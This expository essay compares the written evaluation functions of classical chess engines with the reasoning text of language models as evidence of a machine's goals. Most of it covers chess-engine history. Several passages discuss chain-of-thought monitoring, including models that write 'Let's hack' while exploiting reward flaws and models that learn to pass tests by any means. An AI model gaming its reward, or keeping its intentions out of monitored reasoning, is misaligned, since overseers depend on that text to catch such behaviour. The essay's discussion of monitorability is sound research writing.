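# Inferring a Machine's Goals: Written Evaluation Functions in Chess Engines and Reasoning Text in Language Models

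## The two machines and what can be read in each

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. A language model is a program that generates text, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working before it answers. Either kind of program can pursue an outcome past obstacles, so it makes sense to ask what it is trying to achieve. An observer who sees only its behaviour has to infer the goal from that, while one who can look inside has more evidence. Older chess engines contain a formula, written by people, for how good a position is. Reasoning models contain no such formula, but they produce pages of more or less ordinary language before answering.

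### The classical chess engine

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, gave the design that most later engines inherited. He stored the board as 64 numbers, one per square, each between −6 and +6. Zero meant an empty square, positive numbers meant White's pieces, and negative numbers meant Black's. Another number recorded whose turn it was. Ten small programs, T0 to T9, grouped into three parts, then worked on these numbers.

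Programs T0 to T7 make up the move generator, which lists the legal moves in a position and carries them out. It contains the rules of chess but does not rank the legal moves. A computer with only this part can play chess by picking a legal move at random. Shannon played a few games against that strategy and generally checkmated it in four or five moves.

T8 is the evaluation function, a formula that takes a position and returns a number estimating how good it is for one side. Shannon's example mostly counted pieces, with small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. Engines commonly give the number in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +150 means an advantage worth about a pawn and a half. The program can score a finished game as a win, draw or loss, but it can rarely look far enough ahead to reach one, so it uses the estimate instead. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves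 in a typical position and a game of 40 moves, which gives roughly 10^120 possible continuations from the start.

T9 is the search, which examines possible moves, replies and further moves before choosing one. Its depth is usually measured in plies. A ply is one player's turn, so a White move and Black's reply make two plies. T9 uses the minimax rule, which picks the move with the best worst case, on the assumption that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the player making the move.

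Take a search two plies deep in which White has two moves and Black has two replies to each:

| White's move | Evaluation after Black's first reply | Evaluation after Black's second reply | Worst case for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +300 | −100 | −100 |
| B | +40 | +20 | +20 |

The engine plays B. The +300 is the highest number on the tree, but White would get it only if Black blundered. Shannon's own diagram has three White moves with three replies each, and the worst cases come out at +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. In symbols, if P is the present position, M_i a White move, M_ij a Black reply to it and f the evaluation function, the engine picks the move M_i that attains

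```
max over i of ( min over j of f(M_ij M_i P) )
```

A deeper search keeps alternating between maximum and minimum for as many plies as time allows. The formula evaluates only the positions at the far edge of the search, and every number nearer the root comes from comparing those evaluations.

"Classical engine" here means a program that combines a hand-written evaluation function with a search of this kind. *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), a set of UC Irvine course notes, describes the chess programs of its day as still following Shannon's outline. That design is now largely superseded. Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, gained a neural-network evaluation in August 2020. *Reasoning Through Chess* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) notes that Stockfish's search is still largely classical.

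### The reasoning model

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time, rather than from a formula someone wrote down. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, calls AI "grown more than designed", the product of repeating one simple optimisation step with an enormous amount of computing power.

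The model produces text one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes this cycle for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The network uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again.

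Each run of a standard transformer passes through a fixed stack of layers, so the model can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps before it has to produce output. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts the stack at around 100 layers in the largest models. Information moves up from layer to layer and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back down. A calculation that needs more sequential steps than the stack has layers will not fit into a single run.

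Reasoning text gets round this limit. The model writes an intermediate result as words, the words become part of the input, and the next run starts from them at the bottom layer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the text as a form of working memory (researchers usually call reasoning text "chain of thought"). They argue that a transformer can complete a long enough chain of dependent steps only by passing some of the reasoning through the text. Other relevant reasoning may still be missing from the text, and the argument does not apply to problems short enough to solve within the layers.

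In the output, the reasoning appears between an opening and a closing marker, and the answer follows. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives a typical opening: "Okay, let's try to solve this problem step by step." The reasoning then often includes a first answer, a check, a correction and some alternatives.

The fixed limit on computation per token may be loosening. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*, Kahn (2026) covered reports that part of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that sends intermediate results through some layers again without first turning them into words. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) found no frontier model confirmed to have replaced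 reasoning text altogether as of October 2026. But they treat reliance on the text as a matter of degree, and OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

Language models are trained in two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of mostly human writing, which is the main reason its reasoning text is in human language. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its weights to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. According to Dionisopoulos and colleagues, the reward can come from an automatic check of the answer, a human judge, a model trained to imitate human judges, or another language model acting as judge. For reasoning models, the reward usually depends on the final answer, so training changes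 the text before the answer only indirectly, by favouring text that helps produce answers that score well.

Developers have a reason not to supervise the reasoning text during training. Pachocki argues that if training rewards only outcomes, the model has no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of that text. He concedes that leaving the reasoning unsupervised is getting harder, because models now mix it with messages to people and other programs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.

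### What counts as a goal

A definition of "goal" that fits both machines should not depend on either having feelings. *Learning to Want*, an online supplement to a book on AI, says that a system wants something, in a behavioural sense, if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change. Similarly, a goal here is an outcome that a system reliably steers towards across changed circumstances, whether or not anyone has written it down. A program that forces checkmate from one familiar opening might be replaying stored moves. If it also does so from strange openings, against new opponents and after losing a pawn, then checkmate is its goal.

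Goals in this sense are hard to observe directly because the definition covers circumstances that nobody has tried yet. This is the main reason to look inside a system. Three other things are easier to find there than the goal, and each is easy to mistake for it.

One is the objective in the code, which in a classical engine is the evaluation function together with the terminal scores. Shannon distinguished this objective from the purpose of the exercise, calling checkmate the "ultimate goal" and presenting his formula as a crude approximation. The engine chooses moves to increase the score at the positions where its search stops, and this steers it towards checkmate only to the extent that the score reflects who is winning.

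A language model's nearest equivalent to an evaluation function is its training objective, the quantity that training adjusted the weights to increase. The objective describes how the model was trained, which does not settle what the model now aims for. If developers reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests, the model may learn to aim for working code, or to pass the tests by any means available. Both tendencies earn the same reward as long as the tests are good, and they lead to different behavior only when circumstances change.

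An immediate intention is what a system is trying to do in one episode. A classical engine will give up its queen to win more material a few moves later, but it does not aim to lose queens in general. Korbak and colleagues report that models exploiting a flaw in their reward often state this in their reasoning, in phrases like "Let's hack". Such a line is decent evidence of what the model was trying to do in that episode, but it takes more than one transcript to find out whether the model would do the same in another setting.

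Pachocki makes a similar distinction in different terms. He uses "goal alignment" for whether an AI tries to accomplish the task it is given, and "value alignment" for the principles it holds to when instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. Goals as defined here are closer to his "values" than to his "goals."

### Objective, computation and account

Someone examining a system might read its objective, its computation, or its own account of that computation. The computation is the sequence of operations that led to the output, such as an engine's comparisons of positions or the calculations in a network's layers. The account is any output that describes how the system reached its result.

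*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts what people read in language models into four levels: the internal computation, the raw reasoning text, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation that reaches the user. Each step away from the computation can lose or distort something. A summary, for example, may leave out the hesitations and reversals of the original and make the reasoning look more orderly than it was. The list has no level for the objective, and a list for language models could hardly include one, since developers don't write the objective anywhere in the weights.

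Reasoning text is an awkward case, because it belongs under two headings. It is part of the computation, since the model reads it back and later tokens depend on it. It also reads like an account, in sentences such as "let me check", and a sentence can be useful to the model as input without being a true description of what the layers did. Three terms help to keep the issues apart:

- Reasoning text is legible if a human reader can understand it, accurate or not.
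- It is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Li and colleagues ask for two things here: the network's internal state must encode what the text states, and that encoding must contribute causally to the output.
- A behaviour is monitorable if an observer can detect it from the text and output better than a baseline would, for instance always guessing the most common verdict. This depends on the observer as well as on the model.

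A neat derivation of an answer that the model had in fact recognised from its training data would be legible and unfaithful.

The table sets out what an observer can read in each machine.

| | Classical engine | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Open. Anyone with the source code can read the formula and the terminal scores before the engine plays a move. | Closed. The developer knows what training rewarded, but no line of code states what the trained model aims at. |
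| Computation | Open one step at a time. A reader can check any single comparison; there are far too many to follow. | Mostly closed. Anyone with the weights can record the numbers, but few of them have a known meaning. The part that passes through the text is legible by default. |
| Own account | Nearly absent. The engine prints a score and the line of moves it expects, without reasons. | Open in words, to whoever has access to the raw text. Whether the words are faithful is a further question. |

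How open a model is also depends on who is looking at it. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI's reasoning models show outsiders only summaries of their reasoning. Davies and Bearman found some precedent for wider access, including a pilot in which developers shared raw reasoning text with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, under agreed terms. When a model's weights are published, anyone able to run it can read its raw text and record its internal numbers.

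The engine's formula is exact and complete, but it scores positions, so a reader still has to work out what play will result. The model's text may state a plan outright, but it may leave out part of the plan, and the model might abandon that plan if the task changed. Which of these readings is the better guide to what a system will aim for in situations where nobody has yet observed it?

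## What an evaluation function states and what it leaves out

Of everything in a classical engine, the evaluation function looks most like a written statement of what the program is after. Shannon's version fits on two lines, if Δ stands for White's count of something minus Black's:

```
f(P) = 200·ΔK + 9·ΔQ + 5·ΔR + 3·(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP
       − 0.5·(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1·ΔM + ...
```
K, Q, R, B, N and P are kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I are three kinds of weak pawn: doubled (on the same file as another friendly pawn), backward (behind its neighbours, so they cannot protect it) and isolated (with no friendly pawn on either adjacent file). M is mobility, the number of legal moves a side has. The dots stand for further terms that Shannon left open.

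Suppose White is a knight up and the sides have equal numbers of pawns, but White has one more doubled pawn than Black and six fewer legal moves. The formula gives 3 − 0.5 − 0.6 = +1.9, a net advantage for White worth a little under two pawns.

The formula gives exact relative values. Ten extra legal moves are worth a pawn, and so is getting rid of two pawn weaknesses. A strong player might dispute any of these values, and Shannon himself called the 0.5 and the 0.1 rough estimates. He also thought that the chess principles behind the formula had only statistical validity, since each probably has a counterexample. *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950), a symposium paper from the same year, explains that the terms are so crude because a programmer has to reduce a skilled player's subtle and complex concepts to their simplest form. A player's feeling that a position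 is "free" becomes a count of legal moves, in which an idle king move weighs as much as the start of a winning attack.

The king term is a special case. No legal move captures a king, so both kings are always on the board and ΔK is always zero. Shannon put the 200 there as an artificial way of including checkmate, and noted that any number larger than all the other terms together would do. (If White promoted all eight pawns to queens, White's pieces apart from the king would come to 103.)

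### Longer formulas

Shannon's appendix lists more features that a fuller formula might include: passed pawns, rooks on open files or the seventh rank, knights on advanced squares, pins, and attacks on the squares around the king. Later programmers also added features. *The Historical Development of Computer Chess and its Impact on Artificial Intelligence* describes the typical evaluation function as material balance plus chess knowledge, such as knowledge of pawn structure and king safety. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored positions on roughly 8,000 features. Stockfish before 2020 gave most of its terms two weights, one for the middlegame and one for the endgame, and blended them by how much material was left. An exposed king, for example, is a much greater weakness while the queens are on the board than after most of the pieces have gone.

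Shannon thought that experiments should determine the weights. He sketched a higher-level program that would vary them and keep the values that won the most games, though he did not find the methods then available very practical. Stockfish's developers eventually adopted a similar approach. According to a commenter on the forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, every change to the program must pass a series of games that the engine plays against itself. The developers can therefore keep a weight because of its results, even if it matches no one's opinion about chess and nobody may be able to explain why it has that value.

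The terms themselves stayed readable. When Stockfish's developers removed the last of the hand-written evaluation in 2023, one user complained in a forum thread started by Soszynski (2023), *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*. He wrote that the old formula had about a dozen factors that a player could match to the chapters of a strategy book and switch on or off one at a time.

### A free bishop or checkmate

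Such a formula is not a list of the engine's goals with queens at the top, as a simple position shows. White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a bishop on b1 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. It is White's turn, and the rook can either capture the undefended bishop or move to d8, which is checkmate. The black king's own pawns block its escape, and the bishop can neither block the check nor capture the rook.

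Here is how Shannon's terms score the two moves, counting each side's moves as if it were that side's turn:

| White's move | Material | Mobility | Total | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rxb1 | +5 | 0.1 × (20 − 8) = +1.2 | +6.2 | continues |
| Rd8 | 5 − 3 = +2 | 0.1 × (20 − 0) = +2.0 | +4.0 | White has won |

A program that looked one ply ahead and used only these terms would take the bishop. Adding mobility narrows the gap but does not close it. An engine plays Rd8 because a separate test for finished games runs before the formula. If the side to move is in check and has no legal move, the program returns the terminal score for a loss and never computes the +4.0. With Shannon's figure, the comparison becomes 200 against 6.2.

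The same check can also change the score in the opposite direction. If a player has no legal moves and their king is not in check, the game is a draw by stalemate. When Black is stalemated and White is a queen ahead but otherwise level, the terminal score is 0, but the formula gives more than +9 because it adds a mobility bonus for Black's lack of moves.

The 9 for a queen therefore works as a forecast, because having an extra queen usually leads to winning. The engine gives up the queen as soon as its search finds a better way to win. Someone who had only the formula, without the terminal scores, could not have known that the 9 was a forecast, because a program built to collect queens could use the same number.

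### When the formula stops mattering

Shannon also described a machine that would not need such a formula. It would follow every line of play to the end of the game, since the rules guarantee that every game ends, and mark each ending +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Then it would work backwards by minimax until every move in the present position had one of those three values. The evaluation function would never run, because the search would never stop at an unfinished position, so changing the queen's value from 9 to −9 would not affect the machine's play.

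Some games allow perfect play without any search. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from piles. To evaluate a position, a player can write the size of each pile in binary, one above another, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move loses against correct play. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 become 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player about to move loses. This rule is an evaluation function that gives the exact result rather than an estimate.

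No exact rule for evaluating chess positions is known, and there are far too many continuations to search them all. Shannon's formula is an approximate guide for a player that cannot see the end of the game. Unlike an exact rule, it gives a more or less continuous range of values. To a perfect player, the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one. But real players make mistakes, so being a queen ahead is much safer than being a pawn ahead, and the formula scores it higher.

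The formula largely determines which move such a player makes. A user in the Soszynski thread built two copies of an engine with the same search, one with the old evaluation (part hand-written, part neural network) and one with the new, purely neural evaluation. In one test position, with both searching to a nominal depth of 24 plies, the first copy captured a knight with its queen and scored White as 2.85 pawns behind, while the second moved a rook and scored the game as level. This is one person's test of a handful of positions, but two evaluations that differ at the positions where the search stops can certainly lead to different moves.

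### The horizon

The score depends heavily on where the search stops. If it stops during an exchange of queens, after White has captured but before Black has recaptured, the formula puts White nine points ahead. Shannon therefore wanted the program to apply the formula only to quiet positions. He proposed a second function, g(P), equal to 1 if the position was unstable, for instance if a pawn was attacking a rook, and 0 otherwise. The program would follow each line until g(P) reached 0, within fixed limits. Many later programs used a simpler method, searching all moves to a set depth and then only captures until none was worth making. This second stage is called quiescence search.

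Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, showed that this arrangement produces a strange kind of mistake, which he named the horizon effect. His best-known example appears in modern notation in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, which Friedel (2020) translated from a 1983 article. White has a bishop on a4 that Black's pawns are about to trap. If the bishop retreats to b3, a pawn advances to c4 and attacks it again, and the bishop has no escape. A human player accepts the loss and looks for the best way to continue.

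A program that searches three plies and then examines captures rejects the retreat to b3, because Black's pawn advance to c4 falls on the second ply and the captures that follow show that the bishop is lost. It then tries pushing a pawn to e5, attacking a knight. Black takes the pawn, and the bishop retreats to b3 on the third ply. Black's advance to c4 would be the fourth ply, and the quiescence search leaves it out because it is not a capture. The program scores the line as losing a pawn but saving the bishop, so it plays the pawn push.

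On the next turn the pawn is gone and the bishop is still trapped, so the program looks for another delay and finds one that gives up a rook for a bishop. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

The formula's piece values are reasonable here, since losing a pawn is better than losing a bishop. The error comes from scoring a postponed loss as though it had been prevented. In Berliner's account, anything the formula cannot detect where the search stops does not exist for the program.

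The effect can also make a program convert an advantage too early. In one of his positions, White can push a pawn to the seventh rank at once, and Black has to give up a knight to stop it. Two quiet bishop moves first would have let the pawn queen safely. A three-ply search cannot reach that far, so the program takes the smaller gain and then has to force mate with a bishop and a knight, which is notoriously difficult. In another position, the program moves its king to the most central square it can reach, because the formula rewards a central king. On the next turn every king move lowers the score, and the program has to move the king back. The winning plan was to send the king around the edge of the board.

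An observer who saw only the moves would have trouble making sense of any of this. The programs would seem careless with pawns, impatient, or fond of the centre. Someone who knows the formula and the depth of the search can explain all of this behaviour and even exploit it. Friedel did so in 1983 against a commercial chess computer, the CC Sensory 9, from a position he should have lost. The computer's knight was stuck in a corner, and his king could have taken it immediately, after which the computer would have won easily. He moved his king one square away instead. The computer's search showed that the winning continuation allowed the king to return and take the knight, so it gave up a pawn to push that capture beyond the depth of its search. Two moves later it gave up another pawn, and the game was a draw.

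Searching deeper makes such mistakes rarer. In another of Friedel's test positions, older programs gave up four pawns to save a doomed rook and drew, while current engines find a forced mate in a second or two. But a deeper search still has a horizon. Berliner describes one remedy from his day, extending the most promising line by two more plies, which caught threats that took one move to carry out but missed those that took two. In 1992 the computer scientist Tony Marsland, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, still called the horizon effect an unresolved defect.

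### Fortresses

A fortress is a position in which the weaker side has set up a defence that the stronger side can never break. In the example from the forum post on Stockfish, White has extra rooks but no way to use them, and Black can shuffle the king back and forth for the rest of the game. Beginners can see that nothing will happen, but Stockfish scores the position as clearly winning for White.

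The engine's score becomes correct only when its search reaches a draw under the fifty-move rule. Under this rule, a game is drawn if each side makes fifty moves (100 plies in total) without a capture or a pawn move. An engine that looked 40 plies ahead would first find the draw after about thirty moves of shuffling on each side. Until then, its search stops at unfinished positions, where the evaluation function counts the extra rooks in full.

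The version of Stockfish in the post probably uses a neural evaluation, and according to the post, Leela Chess Zero, which has always used a neural network, does no better. So fortresses are hard for engines in general, and hand-written formulas are only part of the cause. With a hand-written formula, though, a reader can see the gap in advance. Shannon's formula gives two extra rooks +10 whether or not they can ever reach the enemy king, and it has no term for a position that cannot be broken open.

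According to the commenter who described the testing of Stockfish, its developers had done little about fortresses because they are uncommon and code to detect them had not added enough strength to justify the complexity. The developers selected the evaluation for winning games, and it can do that well even if it badly misjudges a rare kind of position.

### Contempt

Several engines have had a setting called contempt, which changes the value of a draw. A draw normally scores 0, but with contempt set to 25 centipawns, the engine scores it as −25.

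An engine may have to choose between forcing a draw by repeating moves and playing on in a position that it evaluates at −15. At the normal setting it scores a draw as 0, so it takes the draw. With contempt at 25 it scores a draw as −25, so it plays on, slightly worse but with chances of winning. Operators use the setting against weaker opponents, who are likely to make mistakes in a long game.

The contempt setting would make no difference to an engine with unlimited search, because minimax depends only on the order of outcomes, and a win would still rank above a draw and a draw above a loss. Contempt matters because an engine with limited search has to compare a certain draw with an estimate of an unfinished position, and the setting determines how high that estimate must be for the engine to turn down the draw.

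Contempt changes the value of a draw but not the formula that scores unfinished games. Adjusting the formula's coefficients changes how the engine scores unfinished games of every kind. Shannon pointed out that a programmer can alter a machine's style this way, for example by giving positional weaknesses high values to produce a positional player.

An engine that turns down a draw in a slightly worse position may have overestimated its chances, or it may have assessed them correctly and been set to avoid draws. Its moves could be identical in both cases, but anyone who can read the settings and the score can tell which it is. One of the clearest advantages of a written objective is that it keeps what the engine predicts separate from what it has been set to prefer.

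### A queen that comes out early

Some regularities in an engine's play are not written anywhere in its code. In the 1970s the philosopher Daniel Dennett cited a chess programmer's complaint that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". Nothing in the program had that meaning, but the remark was still useful, because an opponent who believed it could expect to gain time by repeatedly attacking the queen.

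Shannon's formula shows how this can happen. After 1.e4 e5, it scores the beginner's move 2.Qh5 at +1.3, because White then has 39 legal moves and Black has 26. It scores the standard 2.Nf3 at −0.2, because White has 27 and Black has 29. A program searching one ply ahead would therefore choose the queen move by a margin of a pawn and a half. This difference comes entirely from the mobility term, which has a weight of 0.1, and the formula has no term for where the queen stands.

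Dennett was arguing against the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of mind. The theory's central claim, as Aydede states it in *Language of Thought Hypothesis*, is roughly that to believe or want something is to stand in a certain computational relation to an inner symbol that means that thing. On this view, a want is a sentence in the head, stored in whatever part of the system handles wants. If that is right, a program that thinks it should bring its queen out early ought to contain a symbol with that meaning. Dennett's program contained none, yet describing it as thinking this still predicted what it did.

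Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) with a narrower claim. A system has to represent explicitly the things its computations operate on, but it need not represent the rules it follows. Not every rule could be explicit, because the system would need further rules for applying those. The board positions in a chess program are data, and the program stores them explicitly. "Get the queen out early" would need a symbol only if consulting it were a step in the calculation. In Dennett's program it never was, so on Fodor's view the program never had that thought and no symbol is missing.

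In other respects a chess engine fits Fodor's theory well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* reports that one of his main arguments came from psychological models of decision making, in which a person represents the possible actions, works out their consequences and evaluates them against existing preferences. Shannon's machine chooses moves in much the same way.

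The two philosophers agree about what is in the program but disagree about what it takes for the program to have the attitude. Dennett's "intentional stance" suggests that it is enough if attributing the attitude predicts the program's behaviour well. The other view is that the attitude must also be one of the internal causes of that behaviour. Dennett was not alone in doubting that everyday talk of beliefs and desires picks out inner parts. In his *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988), he recalls that W. V. Quine considered such talk indispensable in practice but an "essentially dramatic idiom", and that many philosophers had agreed.

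To infer an engine's goals, it is more important to know how far the habit of bringing the queen out early extends, and the formula helps with this. If the habit is a by-product of mobility, it should disappear when the programmer sets the mobility weight to zero, and weaken in positions where moving another piece would gain just as many moves. An outcome that changes this easily is not a goal. Checkmate is a much better candidate, at least when the search can reach it.

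A written evaluation therefore gives a reader the exact trade-offs an engine makes at the edge of its search, and the reader can use it with the terminal scores to tell which numbers are only forecasts. Omissions are also easy to check. Anyone can read Shannon's formula and confirm that it has no term for where the queen stands, which they could not establish by watching the program play. But the program still brings its queen out early, and it gives up pawns to delay the loss of a bishop it cannot save. To predict either behavior, a reader would have to combine the formula with the search depth, the stopping rule and the position on the board, which amounts to repeating the engine's calculation.

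## Why a known objective does not make the search readable

Repeating an engine's calculation by hand is impractical at any useful depth. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so plain minimax eight plies deep would have to score 35^8, or about 2.25 trillion, positions. Engines get the same answer from far fewer positions by using alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the decision.

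### How alpha-beta skips moves

Suppose White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the search stops there. The table gives the evaluations in centipawns. The program works through each row from left to right, starting at the top, and never computes the numbers in parentheses.

| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | What the program finds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +30 | +50 | +20 | worth +20 |
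| B | −40 | (+80) | (−900) | worth −40 at most |
| C | +60 | +10 | (+45) | worth +10 at most |

The program has to score all three replies to A. Black would choose the third, so A is worth +20. White can now be sure of at least that much, and the program stores the number as alpha. Black's first reply to B brings White down to −40. Black may have an even better reply, but White already prefers A, so the program drops B. The first reply to C leaves White at +60, so the program continues. The second gives +10, which is below alpha, and the program drops C as well. It plays A after scoring six of the nine positions, and full minimax would have made the same choice.

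In deeper trees the program also keeps a number called beta, the lowest score to which Black can already hold White. Suppose Black has a reply that holds White to +20. If the program finds that White can answer a different reply with a move worth +50, it can skip White's other answers to that reply, because Black will not choose it.

The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it had looked at Black's second reply to C before the first, it would have scored only five positions. If it had tried White's moves in the order B, C, A, it would have scored all nine. The Chessprogramming wiki credits Michael Levin with a formula for the best case in 1961. With b moves in every position, a depth of n plies and the best move always first, the number of positions at the far edge of the search falls from b^n to

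```
b^⌈n/2⌉ + b^⌊n/2⌋ − 1
```

where the brackets mean rounding n/2 up and down. For the small tree this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. The computer scientists Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore later showed that no method of searching such a uniform tree to a fixed depth can do with fewer. With 35 moves and eight plies, the best case is 35^4 + 35^4 − 1 = 3,001,249 positions. Real engines have to guess which move is best before they search it, so they need more than this, but good guesses keep the number far below 2.25 trillion.

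A person checking one position per second nonstop would need about five weeks to get through the best case for a single move. Pruning also makes the record less informative. Black's third reply to B wins White's queen, but the program never examines that reply because a loss of 40 centipawns was enough to reject B. A reader who checked the log to learn what was wrong with B would find only an upper limit on its score.

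### The line the engine expects

Each step in such a search is easy to check, since the program only compares two numbers and keeps one. To understand the search as a whole, a reader would need a reason for the move that is much shorter than the search. Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, point out that a program that looks ahead can answer "why?" by printing its entire tree of analysis, but the tree might have a hundred million nodes and nobody could understand it. They compare this to the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where the many alarms and meter readings led the operators to make more mistakes.

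Engines usually print something much shorter, the principal variation, which is the best line of play for both sides that the search has found. In the small example, it is A followed by Black's third reply, with a score of +20. The score comes from the last position in the line, so a reader who has the evaluation function can apply it to that position and see which terms produced the number. The line also shows the opponent's predicted moves.

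The principal variation leaves out what would happen after other moves, which is often the reason for a move. Suppose White's king is stuck behind its own pawns and Black threatens checkmate along the back rank. White pushes one of the pawns to give the king an escape square. The checkmate never appears in the principal variation because White has just prevented it, so the pawn push looks like a wasted turn. A player can find the threat by entering another move for White and running the engine again, but only if they try the right alternative, and each attempt produces just one more line.

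### Kasparov and Deep Blue

A year before he lost to Deep Blue, Kasparov beat an earlier version of it by four points to two, partly by working out its goals. He lost the first game after the machine gave up a pawn, which he took as a sign of a new kind of intelligence. But in an article quoted in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, he wrote that in the other five games he denied the computer any concrete goal to calculate toward, such as a way to win material. It then drifted without a plan. Knowing the engine's priorities helped him as long as its search could not reach far beyond them.

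Deep Blue won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. Kasparov knew that the machine's goal was to win, and he had a fair idea of how such programs worked, but he misjudged how Deep Blue had chosen particular moves.

People often confuse two of these moves. The first was Deep Blue's 44th move in game 1, which Kasparov won. In a lost position, Deep Blue moved a rook from d5 to d1 for no apparent reason, and the game ended a move later. Fifteen years afterwards, Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, told the statistician Nate Silver that because of a bug, Deep Blue had been unable to select a move and had picked one at random. A Wired article by Klint Finley, reprinted on Chess Daily News, spread the story. Silver, as quoted by Boyd of the University of Houston, argued that the move had shaken Kasparov by convincing him that "the counterintuitive play must be a sign of superior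 intelligence". Other accounts attribute the phrase "superior intelligence" to Kasparov.

Reports from the time give Silver's argument little support. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) describes Kasparov as exuberant while he took questions from the audience after game 1, and says the machine had played exactly as he expected. Two weeks after the match, Kasparov wrote in *Time* that game 2 was the decisive one. Finley's article notes that people disagree about which game the puzzling move came from. It also connects the bug with a comment by grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who praised Deep Blue for "defending while ahead to cut out any hint of countermoves". Deep Blue was losing in game 1, so Seirawan was almost certainly talking about game 2.

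In game 2, Deep Blue could have won material by moving its queen to b6, but it played a quiet bishop move to e4 and kept Kasparov's pieces restricted. Kasparov wrote in Time that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger". After game 3, he suggested that people might have been choosing its moves.

Schaeffer and Plaat, both computer scientists, found nothing mysterious in the bishop move. Deep Blue had spent about 15 minutes on it instead of the usual three, and its principal variation had changed many times. The queen move "failed low", meaning that a deeper look brought its score below the range the search had been expecting. It won material but gave Kasparov too much in return, while the bishop move kept the gains without the drawbacks. All of this lay within the depth of the search. Kasparov could not understand how a machine capable of such a move had then missed an "easy" draw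 at the end of the game, where he could have given check forever instead of resigning. Schaeffer and Plaat explain the oversight in the same way as the fine move, because the draw lay slightly beyond the search depth. (Kasparov had missed it too.)

Some of Deep Blue's patient play came from its programmers. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* reports that Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who worked with the team, had taught them that it can be better to gather pieces behind a closed file and choose later when to open it. They wrote this idea into the code, and Deep Blue used it in game 2 to keep up the pressure. Anyone with access to the code could have found the idea there, but Kasparov could see only the moves.

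Kasparov demanded printouts of the machine's analysis, and IBM refused. According to Hoekenga (2007), in *Mind over Machine*, Benjamin later said that nobody would expect a human player to explain, in the middle of a match, every variation he had considered. Hoekenga writes that IBM handed over the printouts the day after the match. Kasparov, in Hoekenga's account, complained that they showed the lines the computer had considered but not why it chose one. But Kasparov wrote in *Time* that he still had not received the complete printouts. Both accounts may be true if IBM gave him only some of them.

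A complete log showing the queen move's score falling and the bishop move taking its place would have been good evidence against the accusation of cheating, because it would suggest that the machine had chosen the move itself. Schaeffer and Plaat called the accusation unsubstantiated in any case. But Kasparov also wanted a reason in chess terms, which a log of moves and scores does not contain.

### Perfect play from a table

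In a game like this, some of the difficulty comes from the engine's imperfect estimates and limited depth. An endgame tablebase has neither problem, because it lists every position that can arise with a few given pieces, along with the exact result and the best move for each. The program that builds it works backwards from checkmate. It first marks every position in which one side is checkmated, then marks as a win in one every position where the player to move can give checkmate. It marks a position as a loss if all of the player's moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. It repeats these steps until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws. The objective is clear, since the winning side mates as quickly as possible and the losing side holds out as long as possible.

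Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a table of this kind in Toronto in 1977. It covered king and queen against king and rook, an endgame of about four million positions. The side with the queen wins in nearly every case, and masters could ordinarily do so against anyone. As Michie and Johnston tell it, Thompson invited two International Masters to play the side with the queen against the table: Hans Berliner, who had described the horizon effect three years earlier, and the Canadian champion Lawrence Day. They tried many times and failed, although every position they faced was a win for them.

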